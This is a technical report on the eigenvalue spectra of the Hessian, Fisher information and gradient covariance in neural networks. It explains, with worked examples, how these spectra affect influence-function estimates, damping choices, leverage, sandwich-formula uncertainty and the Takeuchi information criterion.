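Suppose three equally large classes have mean gradients (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (−3, −3, 0). Within each class, half the gradients lie ½ above the mean in the third coordinate and half lie ½ below it. Then

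S_between = [[6, 3, 0], [3, 6, 0], [0, 0, 0]]

S_within = diag(0, 0, 1/4)

and S has the eigenvalues 9, 3 and 1/4. The eigenvector for 9 points along (1, 1, 0), which separates the third class from the other two. The eigenvector for 3 points along (1, −1, 0), which separates the first class from the second. So a leading eigenvector is a contrast between classes and need not belong to any one of them. The differences among examples of the same class appear only in the smallest eigenvalue.

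*Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) proves that outlier eigenvalues must appear in a simple setting where each class is a cloud of points with variance 1/λ around its centre. For logistic regression, the largest bulk eigenvalue is at most a constant divided by λ, so it shrinks as the clouds tighten, while at least one outlier stays above a fixed positive level. The result holds for both the Hessian and the corresponding matrix of gradients.

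### The same classes in the Fisher information

To test the class explanation, Papyan grouped the gradients that make up the Fisher information by true class and hypothetical label, took the mean of each group, and averaged the group means over the wrong labels to get one mean per class. Subtracting the contribution of the class means from the matrix removed the C outliers. Subtracting the variation among group means removed a small cluster at the lower end of the spectrum, and subtracting the variation within groups removed the main bulk.

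These class means are related to M, even though M uses only the actual labels, because for any input the gradients under all possible labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities, sum to zero. The weighted sum over the wrong labels therefore equals minus the actual label's probability times its gradient.

In the earlier example, the classifier assigns probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first class is correct, the derivatives with respect to the scores under the two wrong labels are (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). Weighting these by the wrong labels' probabilities, 0.2 and 0.1, and adding gives (0.21, −0.14, −0.07), which is −0.7 times the actual-label derivative (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

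*Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (Liao and Kyrillidis, 2026) uses this identity to show that Papyan's class means span the same space as class averages of the actual-label gradients, weighted by the probability of the true class. It also proves that dropping the weights barely rotates this space if the spread within classes is small relative to the class means. This helps explain how M and the Fisher information can share their leading eigenvectors even though they weight individual examples so differently.

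Without centring, the class means can span C dimensions instead of C − 1, with the extra dimension coming from the mean gradient ḡ. In the two networks where Liao and Kyrillidis compared the lengths of ḡ and the class means, ḡ was much shorter for most of training, so centring removed only a weak direction.

### Agreement with the Hessian

Liao and Kyrillidis measured both matrices in three image classifiers with ten classes each. They trained every network four times from new random weights, using cross-entropy loss and plain stochastic gradient descent.

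| Network | Training images | Gap after the ninth eigenvalue | Leading nine-dimensional subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | 10,000 MNIST digits | Clear | Stable |
| Two convolutional layers | 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | Clear | Stable |
| Three convolutional layers with batch normalisation | 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | None | Unstable |

To compare subspaces, put the K leading eigenvectors of one matrix in the columns of U and those of the other in the columns of U′. The overlap is

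‖UᵀU′‖² / K

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. For random subspaces it is about K/p, which for K = 9 in the fully connected network (about 235,000 parameters) is 0.00004.

A high overlap between consecutive checkpoints doesn't prove that a subspace is stable. With a small learning rate, the parameters hardly move between checkpoints, so the eigenvectors have little opportunity to turn. Liao and Kyrillidis therefore also measure instability, which they define as

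√(1 − overlap) / ‖θ − θ′‖

where θ and θ′ are the parameters at the two checkpoints. An overlap of 0.99 gives an instability of 1 if the parameters moved a distance of 0.1, but 0.01 if they moved a distance of 10. Instability can be misleading too, because the numerator never exceeds 1 and a large enough move makes the ratio small. A stable subspace needs both high overlap and low instability.

The experiments used K = 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20. In the first two networks, almost every choice gave near-perfect overlap between consecutive Hessians, but only K = 9 also gave consistently low instability. The gradient covariance behaved similarly. At K = 9, the leading subspaces of the Hessian and the gradient covariance overlapped almost perfectly. The space spanned by the centred class means stayed very close to the covariance's leading subspace throughout training.

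Liao and Kyrillidis suggest that a smaller K splits a group of eigenvectors that rotate among themselves, while a larger K adds unstable directions from the bulk. If so, the nine-dimensional subspace is more reliable than any single eigenvector in it, and interpreting the third eigenvector on its own, for example, is risky.

They also derive a limit on how fast the class-mean subspace can rotate. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, m_c changes at the rate −H_c ḡ, where H_c is the Hessian of the average loss on class c. Only the component of this change outside the subspace can rotate it. That component is small if the Hessian has little curvature outside the subspace, so a clear gap between outliers and bulk slows the rotation. They assume this gap exists and don't explain its origin.

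The batch-normalised network did not fit the pattern. Its consecutive subspaces still overlapped almost perfectly, but by the instability measure they had not settled. The class-mean subspace had an overlap of only 0.6 with the Hessian's leading nine eigenvectors. Liao and Kyrillidis did not establish the cause. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current batch, is an obvious candidate, but this network also had an extra layer. During training, batch normalisation makes the loss on one example depend on the others in its batch, so the per-example gradient no longer has a unique definition.

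### Further down the spectrum

Influence estimates also depend on eigenvectors outside the leading subspace. *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* compares some of these eigenvectors in a two-layer Transformer trained with squared error to classify the sentiment of 1,000 short texts. The comparison covers the second layer's query, key and value weight matrices, each with 4,096 entries, after 100 and 1,000 training steps.

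The published figures are square roots of the overlap defined above. Squaring them puts them on the scale that Liao and Kyrillidis use.

| Eigenvectors compared | Published figure | Overlap | Overlap of random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.56 to 0.80 | 0.001 |
| 180 to 200 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.008 to 0.011 | 0.005 |

The top five eigenvectors agree far better than chance, whereas those ranked 180 to 200 have only about twice the overlap of random subspaces. Class means cannot explain all of the agreement in the top five. An overlap of 0.56 between five-dimensional subspaces amounts to 2.8 shared dimensions, but the means of two classes span only two dimensions, or one after centring.

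The low figure for the tail may partly reflect sampling error. The covariance in this experiment comes from 200 gradients, so it has at most 200 non-zero eigenvalues, and eigenvectors 180 to 200 are the last that the sample can determine. Their estimates would be poor even if the true eigenvectors matched the Hessian's. The comparison also pairs eigenvectors of equal rank, so it misses any direction that ranks 190th in one matrix and 300th in the other.

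Each of the 200 gradients is an average over a batch, which also affects the top of the spectrum. If each batch has b independently drawn examples, the expected second moment of these gradients is S/b + ḡḡᵀ. Because batching shrinks only the scatter term, the mean gradient may affect these leading eigenvectors more than it would affect those of M.

*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports apparently better agreement between the noise covariance and the Hessian. In a digit classifier and a character-level language model with 960 parameters, the covariance was nearly diagonal in the Hessian's eigenvector basis. But that check compares the total size of the diagonal entries with the total size of the rest. The largest entries dominate both totals, so the tail could still be poorly aligned. Even when the two matrices share eigenvectors, their eigenvalues need not be proportional. *On the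 Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports that the covariance grows faster than the curvature.

### Real and random data

If shared features produce the large eigenvalues, data without shared features should have a flatter spectrum. Feder and colleagues tested this by training a convolutional network with 7,154 parameters on three versions of a 10,000-sample dataset: real MNIST digits, digits with random labels, and random images. They plotted the eigenvalues of the covariance of the log-likelihood gradients.

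The eigenvalues fell rapidly for the real digits but barely decayed for random labels and random images, which also produced larger gradients. The random data therefore had a higher effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry the variance. Feder and colleagues interpret this difference to mean that the network needs a few parameter directions for real digits and all of them for data that it can only memorise.

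The eigenvalues can still vary considerably in a spectrum with "almost no decay". With 7,154 parameters and 10,000 examples, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that the largest eigenvalue would be about 140 times the smallest if the gradients had no preferred direction.

The experiment also changes both the labels and how well the network fits them, because a network fits real digits better than random labels. In a well-fitted network, the large gradients of a few misclassified examples could produce a steep spectrum even if those examples had nothing in common. Computing the Fisher information for the same networks would help separate the two explanations, since it doesn't depend on the actual labels. Comparing the networks at equal training loss would also help. Feder and colleagues describe the experiment as small-scale and call for more systematic evidence.

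### Language models

A language model's classes are the tens of thousands of tokens it can predict, so the limit of C − 1 is too high to imply a small number of outliers. Token frequencies are also very uneven, and S_between weights each class mean by the class's share of the data, so common tokens should contribute most to the leading eigenvalues.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found isolated outliers in the Hessian spectrum of Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter open language model, using text from its training data set. They estimated the curvature along a direction from the difference between gradients at two nearby parameter settings. The outliers were clear when the step size was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. With a step of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻², the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix, so an apparent absence of outliers can be a numerical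 artefact.

Using 30 times as much text hardly changed the spectrum. But *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), which used smaller samples, found that the largest eigenvalue grew and more of the spectrum became negative as the share of training data sampled fell from 1% to 0.01%. The two results would be consistent if the spectrum changes little once the sample is large enough.

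Granziol and Juarev found very large negative Hessian eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They take these as a sign that the model had not memorised the test text, since the loss on that text could still fall steeply in some directions. M cannot reproduce this part of the Hessian because M has no negative eigenvalues.

However, the measurement is coarse because it used only ten steps of the Lanczos algorithm, which approximates a matrix's extreme eigenvalues from repeated multiplications. *HessFormer* (2025), which examined a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, was also limited to about ten steps, because rounding errors produced spurious copies of eigenvalues. Ten steps yield at most ten distinct eigenvalue estimates per starting vector, too few to count the outliers of a model with tens of thousands of classes.

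Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement*, compared gradients directly with the Hessian over 20,000 training steps of a 120-million-parameter language model. They wrote each weight matrix's gradient as a matrix of the same shape and took its top 50 or 100 right singular vectors, which are the main directions of its rows. They then measured how much of the Hessian's top 200 eigenvectors lay in the space of weight changes whose rows are combinations of those directions. In the layer they plotted, this space covered the eigenvectors well throughout training. Coverage was weaker when they used columns instead of rows.

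This is a much easier test to pass than matching eigenvectors. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, the weight changes allowed by 100 right singular vectors form a space of 76,800 dimensions, or 13% of the total, and only 200 eigenvectors have to fit in it. Random directions would have a coverage of only 0.13, so good coverage shows that the gradients contain information about the Hessian's leading directions. But the test uses the singular vectors of a single gradient matrix, not the scatter of per-example gradients, so it doesn't show whether the leading eigenvectors of M match the Hessian's in a language model.

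## How do eigenvalues and eigenvectors enter an influence estimate?

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had more or less weight in training. The formula includes the inverse of a curvature matrix, so it divides each eigenvector's contribution by its eigenvalue. Directions with small eigenvalues can therefore dominate the estimate, to a degree that depends on the amount of damping.

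### From a zero gradient to an estimate

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The derivation starts from parameters θ* that minimise the average training loss L. Give example i an extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the new minimum, of L(θ) + ε ℓ_i(θ). Each example already has weight 1/n in the average, so ε = −1/n removes example i and ε = 1/n adds a second copy. The gradient is zero at a minimum:

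∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ_i(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε = 0 gives

H (dθ/dε) + g_i = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g_i

Now let f(θ) be the behaviour in question, such as the loss on a test example, and let g_q be its gradient. By the chain rule, removing example i changes f by about

(1/n) g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

If f is a loss, a positive value means that removing the example would increase the loss. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) uses this sign convention. Papers that describe adding an example use the opposite sign.

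The derivation assumes a unique minimum, at least near θ*. Otherwise θ(ε) is not well defined and H may have no inverse. The derivation also assumes that training has converged, because the first equation holds only where the gradient is zero. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that an overparameterised network has many minima, so retraining from a fresh start can reach a different one. They add that if the original training stopped early, retraining from its final parameters without the example also trains the model for longer, and this extra training may cause much of the measured change.

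The last assumption is that the weight changes only slightly. The formula takes the slope at ε = 0 and extrapolates linearly to ε = −1/n. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a further approximation, which treats f as linear in the parameters. Because both steps are linear, the estimate for removing a group of examples is the sum of the estimates for its members, even when some are near-duplicates.

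A small model shows the error that the linear steps introduce when the other assumptions hold. It predicts one number, a, for every example in group A and another, b, for every example in group B, and its loss is half the squared error. The labels are −1 and 1 in group A, and −3 and 3 in group B. The minimum is at a = b = 0, and H = diag(½, ½) because each parameter affects half of the four examples.

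| Example removed | True shift in its group's prediction | Estimated shift | True rise in its own loss | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1, group A | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Label 3, group B | −3 | −1.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

The estimated shifts are half the true shifts, and the estimated rises in loss are a third of the true rises. The ratio between the groups is still correct, since the example from group B has nine times the effect in both columns. The errors are large because one example makes up half of its group, and they would almost disappear in groups of a thousand examples.

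### One term per eigenvector

Suppose the curvature matrix is the empirical Fisher M, with eigenvectors u_k and eigenvalues λ_k. (The algebra is the same for any of the other curvature matrices.) In the basis of its eigenvectors M is diagonal, so inverting it means dividing each coordinate by the matching eigenvalue. Damping first adds a constant δ to every eigenvalue:

g_qᵀ(M + δI)⁻¹g_i = Σ_k (u_k·g_q)(u_k·g_i) / (λ_k + δ)

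The factor 1/n is the same for every example and does not affect rankings, so it is left out here.

The first factor, u_k·g_q, is the rate at which the queried behaviour changes as the parameters move along u_k. If this rate is zero, u_k contributes nothing to the influence estimate, however large the training gradients are along it.

The second factor, u_k·g_i, is the component of example i's gradient along u_k, and it depends on how badly the model fits the example. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, prove that for squared error and logistic loss, influence equals the sensitivity of the prediction to the example's label, multiplied by the example's residual. To first order, deleting an example has the same effect as changing its label to the model's current prediction. An example the model already fits therefore has almost no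 influence, even if changing its label would alter the model considerably.

Their test on Californian house prices shows the difference. They raised the capped prices in the data set by 5% to 50% and retrained the model. Label sensitivities predicted the resulting changes with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Influence scores reached at most 0.27, because they measure the effect of changing an example's weight, not its label.

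The third factor, 1/(λ_k + δ), determines how far the parameters move in response to a push. If λ_k is a large eigenvalue of the Hessian, the average loss rises steeply along u_k, so reweighting one example shifts the minimum only slightly in that direction. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the effect for a Gauss-Newton matrix as down-weighting directions in which small parameter changes would strongly alter the model's predictions on reference data.

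Take the three gradients (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1) from earlier, for which M = diag(6, 1/3), and a query with gradient (1, 1). Without damping, the first two examples each score 3/6 = 0.5 and the third scores 1/(1/3) = 3. Their plain dot products with the query are 3, 3 and 1, so dividing by the eigenvalues has reversed the order. (The mean of these gradients is not zero, so the scores illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict what retraining would do.)

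Small eigenvalues dominate the score when δ is small because each λ_k is the mean squared projection of the training gradients on u_k. The k-th term of g_iᵀM⁻¹g_i therefore averages λ_k/λ_k = 1 over the training set for every non-zero eigenvalue. If M has 10 large eigenvalues and 990 small ones, the small ones contribute 99% of the average score of an example on itself. In trained networks, M has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, so most of an undamped score can come from the small ones.

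Dividing by a small eigenvalue also amplifies errors. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) shows that the variance of an estimate along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_k grows as 1/λ_k². An error of 0.01 in a gradient's projection becomes an error of 100 after division by an eigenvalue of 0.0001.

When the curvature matrix is M, a term whose eigenvalue is exactly zero can be left out of the influence estimate. Every training gradient is orthogonal to that term's eigenvector, so the numerator is also zero. The pseudoinverse omits the term because it inverts only the non-zero eigenvalues. The part of a query gradient that lies in these directions therefore has no effect on the score, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*. With the Hessian, the numerator may not be zero, because a training gradient can have a non-zero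 projection on a direction in which the Hessian has no curvature.

### Leverage

The leverage of example i is its undamped score on itself, divided by n:

h_i = g_iᵀM⁻¹g_i / n

It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the example alone accounts for its own direction. The sum of the leverages follows from the definition of M:

Σ_i h_i = trace(M⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ) = trace(M⁻¹M) = rank of M

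If M⁻¹ is a pseudoinverse, M⁻¹M is diagonal in M's eigenbasis, with a 1 for each non-zero eigenvalue of M and zeros elsewhere. Its trace therefore equals the number of independent directions that the training gradients span, and the examples' leverages sum to this fixed total.

In the three-gradient example, the first two leverages are each 9/6 ÷ 3 = 0.5 and the third is 1/(1/3) ÷ 3 = 1. They sum to 2, the rank of M. The third example has the highest leverage despite having the smallest gradient, because the first two gradients share one direction and the third is the only gradient in the other.

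The eigenvectors v of the Gram matrix show why length drops out of the leverage h_i. The squared entry v_i² is example i's share of an eigenvalue, and h_i is the sum of these shares over all the non-zero eigenvalues. A share of a tiny eigenvalue therefore counts as much as the same share of a huge one. If the third gradient were (0, 0.001) instead of (0, 1), its leverage would still be 1. When all the gradients are linearly independent, which is possible if p exceeds n, every leverage equals 1, so leverage can't rank the examples.

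In linear regression, "leverage" traditionally means the same formula with the input features x_i in place of the gradients, so it doesn't depend on the labels. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) shows that for linear regression with the Hessian as the curvature matrix, an example's influence on its own loss is proportional to its squared residual times its feature leverage, so a point needs both an unusual input and a poor fit to score highly. With M as the curvature matrix, the inverted matrix also contains the squared residuals, so they can cancel.

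Feature leverage also shows when a change in an example's weight is too large for the influence formula to be accurate. In linear regression, the exact shift in the parameters after deleting example i is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h_i, where h_i is the example's feature leverage. Every feature leverage in the two-group model is ½, so the correction doubles the estimated shifts of −0.5 and −1.5 to the true values, −1 and −3. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) applies the same correction, with a generalised leverage, to models such as logistic regression. Removing an example with leverage close to 1 is never a small change, because the remaining data barely constrain the parameters in that example's direction.

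### Damping

With δ = 1, the scores g_iᵀ(M + δI)⁻¹g_i of the three toy examples are 9/7, 9/7 and 3/4 (about 1.29, 1.29 and 0.75), so the lone example goes from having the highest score to having the lowest.

| Damping δ | First two examples (each) | Third example | Active directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.32 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

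The two examples swap places at a damping of δ = 3/8, but for the query with gradient (1, 1) they do not swap until δ = 2.5. The damping at which they swap therefore depends on the query, and a ranking published without its damping value is incomplete.

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, show how this works by measuring each gradient's projection on u_k in units of √λ_k. Writing c for these rescaled projections, the estimate becomes

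Σ_k [λ_k / (λ_k + δ)] c_q,k c_i,k

The rescaled projections of the training gradients on M's eigenvectors have a mean square of 1 in every direction, so on average only the bracketed term treats large and small eigenvalues differently. Choe and colleagues assume that query gradients have the same distribution as training gradients, because the model itself generated the query text. The bracketed term is 0.99 for an eigenvalue 100 times larger than δ, 0.5 for one equal to δ, and about 0.01 for one 100 times smaller. Damping therefore reduces the contribution of small-eigenvalue directions gradually, whereas keeping only the top eigenvectors would remove it entirely.

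The sum of the brackets, Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + δ), measures how many directions damping leaves active. It equals the rank of M at δ = 0 and falls towards zero as δ grows. It is also the sum of the damped leverages, g_iᵀ(M + δI)⁻¹g_i / n, which statisticians call ridge leverage scores. *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees* (2014) introduced these scores in work on regression. *Recursive Sampling for the Nyström Method* (2016) gives the sum the names "effective dimension" and "degrees of freedom". *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2023) calls it the "effective rank", but elsewhere in this report that term means an entropy-based quantity that does not depend on δ.

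With a soft cut-off, many small eigenvalues can together add more to the count of active directions than a few large ones. Suppose M has 10 eigenvalues of 100 and 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.1. With δ = 1, ten times the small eigenvalues, each small direction keeps only about 9% of its weight. Together the small directions still add about 91 to the count, while the large ones add about 10.

Damping can also be interpreted in terms of training. A weight-decay penalty (δ/2)‖θ‖² adds δI to the Hessian of the training objective, so the formula for a model trained with that penalty should include damping of exactly this size. Bae and colleagues show that any further damping corresponds to retraining with a penalty (δ/2)‖θ − θ*‖², which holds the parameters near their trained values instead of near zero. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) derives the same damped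 formula from a probability distribution over parameters, where δ sets how tightly the distribution is concentrated around θ*.

Bae and colleagues also liken damping to training for a limited number of steps. Along a nearly flat direction, t gradient steps of size η move the parameters by about ηt times the change in the gradient caused by reweighting the example. The formula with damping δ moves them by about 1/δ times that change. With η = 0.1, a damping of 0.01 therefore corresponds to roughly 1,000 steps.

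δ has no agreed value. Choe and colleagues set it to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue in each layer, following *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). In the toy example, that rule gives 0.32, just below the point where the order changes. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the accuracy of influence scores often rises to a single peak and then falls as δ increases. It also proposes a way to choose δ without retraining.

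Published damping values may also need converting. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that some software adds damping to a matrix that is summed, rather than averaged, over the training set, which makes the reported value n times larger for the same effect. For the toy gradients, δ = 1 on M corresponds to 3 on the summed matrix.

### The plain dot product

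Replacing the curvature matrix with the identity leaves the dot product of the two gradients:

g_q·g_i = Σ_k (u_k·g_q)(u_k·g_i)

The dot product gives every direction the same weight, so the largest projections dominate. The toy examples' scores on themselves become their squared lengths, 9, 9 and 1. Heavy damping gives nearly the same scores up to a constant factor, because every denominator is close to δ once δ far exceeds the largest eigenvalue. The choice of δ therefore sets where the score falls between leverage, which doesn't depend on the length of a gradient that is alone in its direction, and the dot product, which doesn't depend on how many other examples share that direction.

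Grosse and colleagues compared the dot product with curvature-based estimates that use the Gauss-Newton matrix, on models ranging from small regression networks to a language model with 810 million parameters. For the language model, the training texts that the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable relation to the query. The curvature-based estimates correlated better with the target on every task. This target was the minimum of a modified objective that keeps the predictions and parameters close to those of the trained model, rather than the result of ordinary retraining. The comparison shows that curvature matters for this target, but the target favours estimates that use curvature, because linearising the modified objective produces exactly the damped Gauss-Newton formula.

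### Using the empirical Fisher as the curvature matrix

The derivation uses the Hessian. Choe and colleagues replace it with the Fisher information, and then replace that with M. Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, bound the error that the first replacement causes in the estimated parameters for strongly convex problems. The second replacement again requires the actual labels to resemble draws from the model's predictions. *HyperINF* (2024) casts doubt on both this condition and convergence in the training of large language models.

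If M were a constant multiple of the Hessian, every undamped score would be wrong by the same factor, so the ranking of training examples would not change. The ranking can change if the relative scale of different directions in M is wrong.

The two-group model meets every condition in the derivation and still shows the problem. At its minimum, M = diag(½, 4½) and the Hessian is diag(½, ½). The squared residuals in group A average 1, the variance that squared error assumes, so the two matrices agree there. In group B they average 9, so M's entry is nine times the Hessian's. When M replaces the Hessian, the estimated rise in loss from removing the label 3 falls from 4.5 to 0.5, the same as the estimate for removing the label 1 from group A. Dividing by M cancels the difference in residuals that makes the label 3 more influential. When the model is retrained, the loss rises by 13.5 without the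 label 3 and by 1.5 without the label 1.

Some evidence from practice is more encouraging. *RelatIF* (2020) reported that the Fisher and the Hessian returned similar examples. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2022) found that M approximated exact influence scores well in small networks. These had at most three layers, with five units per hidden layer, and classified an artificial data set with two separable classes. Grosse and colleagues avoided the second replacement in their language models by sampling labels from the model's predictions. In the two-group model, the plain dot product would also have preserved the correct ratio of nine to one, but only because the Hessian there is a multiple of the identity.

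## Does a large eigenvalue mean more or less sensitivity to the data?

A large eigenvalue of the curvature matrix suggests less sensitivity, because the data tightly constrain the parameters in that direction and an influence estimate divides by the eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue of the gradient covariance suggests more sensitivity, because the per-example gradients vary widely in that direction and a new sample would move the fit. The actual sensitivity depends on the gradient variance divided by the square of the curvature, so neither spectrum alone is enough to calculate it.

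### How the fit varies from sample to sample

Suppose the n training examples are a random sample from a larger population. Let θ* minimise the expected loss over the population, and let θ̂ minimise the average loss on the sample. In this section, C again stands for the gradient covariance, not the number of classes.

The sample's mean gradient ḡ is zero at θ̂. Expanding it around θ* gives

0 ≈ ḡ(θ*) + H(θ̂ − θ*), so θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ḡ(θ*)

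At θ*, the mean gradient ḡ averages n independent gradients with mean zero and covariance C, so its own covariance is C/n. Multiplying a random vector by H⁻¹ multiplies its covariance by H⁻¹ on both sides:

Cov(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula. *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) explains that it holds in large samples for any well-behaved estimator that minimises a sample average. C/n describes how much the average gradient varies between samples, and H⁻¹ describes how far the parameters move in response.

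If H and C share an eigenvector, with eigenvalues h and c, the variance of the fit along it is c/(nh²), which doubles when c doubles and falls by a factor of four when h doubles. If C = H, which requires labels that resemble draws from the model's predictions, the covariance of the fit is H⁻¹/n. A large eigenvalue of the gradient covariance reliably means less sensitivity only in this case.

If c is proportional to h^γ, the variance is proportional to h^(γ−2), which falls as h grows if γ is below 2 and rises if γ is above 2. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* found that the covariance grows faster than the curvature, so γ is above 1. Strongly curved directions are therefore less stable, relative to flat ones, than they would be if the variance were H⁻¹/n.

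Removing example i shifts the parameters by about H⁻¹g_i/n. Adding up the outer products of these n shifts gives H⁻¹MH⁻¹/n, and M equals C at the minimum. Along any direction, the variance of the fit under resampling is therefore the sum of the squared shifts from removing each example in turn. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, prove a version of this for very small changes in an example's weight. Their proof requires a local minimum with an invertible Hessian, but not a unique minimum or a correctly specified model.

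### Estimating a mean

For the loss (θ − y)²/2, with data of variance 4 and n = 100, the fitted θ is the sample mean. The second derivative H is 1. The gradient on each example is θ − y, which has variance 4, so C = 4. The sandwich formula gives 4/100 = 0.04, which is exactly the variance of the sample mean.

| Variance of the data | True variance of the estimate | H⁻¹/n | C⁻¹/n |
|---|---|---|---|
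| 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

The three columns agree only when the data have variance 1, which is what this loss assumes. The inverse Hessian doesn't change with the noise. The inverse gradient covariance changes in the wrong direction, so noisier data make the estimate look more certain. When the variance is 4, this column is too small by a factor of 16, and collecting more data doesn't correct the error because every column shrinks as 1/n.

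### Uncertainty estimates in networks

Multiplying the parameter covariance on both sides by a prediction's gradient gives the variance of that prediction. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019) compared the inverse Hessian, the inverse of M and the sandwich formula as estimates of the parameter covariance. They used two convolutional networks with about 93,000 and 123,000 parameters, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Across the test images, the three sets of uncertainty estimates were almost perfectly correlated and differed only in their overall level.

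The experiment favoured this agreement because neither network had overfitted. Each had nearly the same accuracy on training and test images (97.9% and 98.1% on MNIST, 70.1% and 68.7% on CIFAR-10), so C may have been close to a multiple of H.

Nilsen and colleagues also trained with a weight penalty and added its constant, λ = 0.01, to both H and M, including the M in the middle of the sandwich. All three methods therefore give a variance of 1/(nλ) in directions where the data contribute almost nothing to either matrix. But resampling the data would hardly move the parameters in those directions, because the penalty is the same for every sample. This discrepancy matters little for ordinary test images, because Nilsen and colleagues found that the predictions barely depend on those directions. It matters more for unfamiliar images, whose predictions can depend on them.

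Schmitt and colleagues used the inverse of M's diagonal to estimate uncertainty in a smaller version of GraphCast, a neural weather model. They tested the method on quantities such as rainfall and wind power. The estimates were nearly as good as those from an ensemble of separately trained models and took much less computation. However, two of the three measures of quality were unaffected by the overall scale of the variance, and for the third they fitted the scale on separate data, so the test could not have detected an error like the factor of 16 above.

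### The Takeuchi information criterion

The same matrices predict the gap between test and training loss. Near θ*, a displacement d raises the expected loss by ½dᵀHd. Averaged over samples, the displacement of θ̂ raises it by

½ tr(H · H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n) = tr(H⁻¹C)/(2n)

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The training loss has roughly the same curvature but has its minimum at θ̂, so it is lower at θ̂ than at θ* by the same amount. Adding the two differences gives

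expected test loss − expected training loss ≈ tr(H⁻¹C)/n

This is the correction term in the information criterion that Kei Takeuchi published in 1976. In the mean-estimation example it equals 0.04, which is exactly the gap between the expected test loss of 2.02 and the expected training loss of 1.98. When C = H, the trace is the number of parameters p and the gap is p/n, which is the correction in the older Akaike information criterion. In the example, Akaike's correction would predict a gap of only 0.01.

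A shared eigenvector contributes c/(nh) to the gap and c/(nh²) to the parameter variance. The gap term has an extra factor of h because the same parameter change raises the loss more where the curvature is higher. When c = h, every direction contributes 1/n to the gap, whatever its eigenvalue.

At a minimum, the Takeuchi gap is also the average estimated rise in an example's own loss when that example is removed:

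tr(H⁻¹M)/n = (1/n) Σ_i (g_iᵀH⁻¹g_i / n)

In the two-group model from the previous section, this average is 2.5. If M replaces H, the criterion becomes the rank of M divided by n, which is 0.5 here no matter how noisy the labels are.

### Tests on small networks

In *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues tested the criterion on models small enough to compute every matrix exactly. They converted images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to greyscale and shrank them to 7 by 7 pixels. The models were logistic regression, fully connected networks with one and two hidden layers, and two small convolutional networks. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training examples (5,000 to 50,000), and measured the matrices throughout training.

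Thomas and colleagues compared the scale of the matrices using the ratio of their traces, and their direction using the cosine between them, treating each matrix as a vector of its entries. H pointed in a different direction from C and F at the start of training, but all three soon became closely aligned. F and H also had nearly the same scale, while C was larger. On the training data, C and F could still differ substantially when the training loss was low. They explain this with a bound on the distance between C and F, which depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A single example that the model gives a tiny probability can make the bound very large while hardly affecting the average loss.

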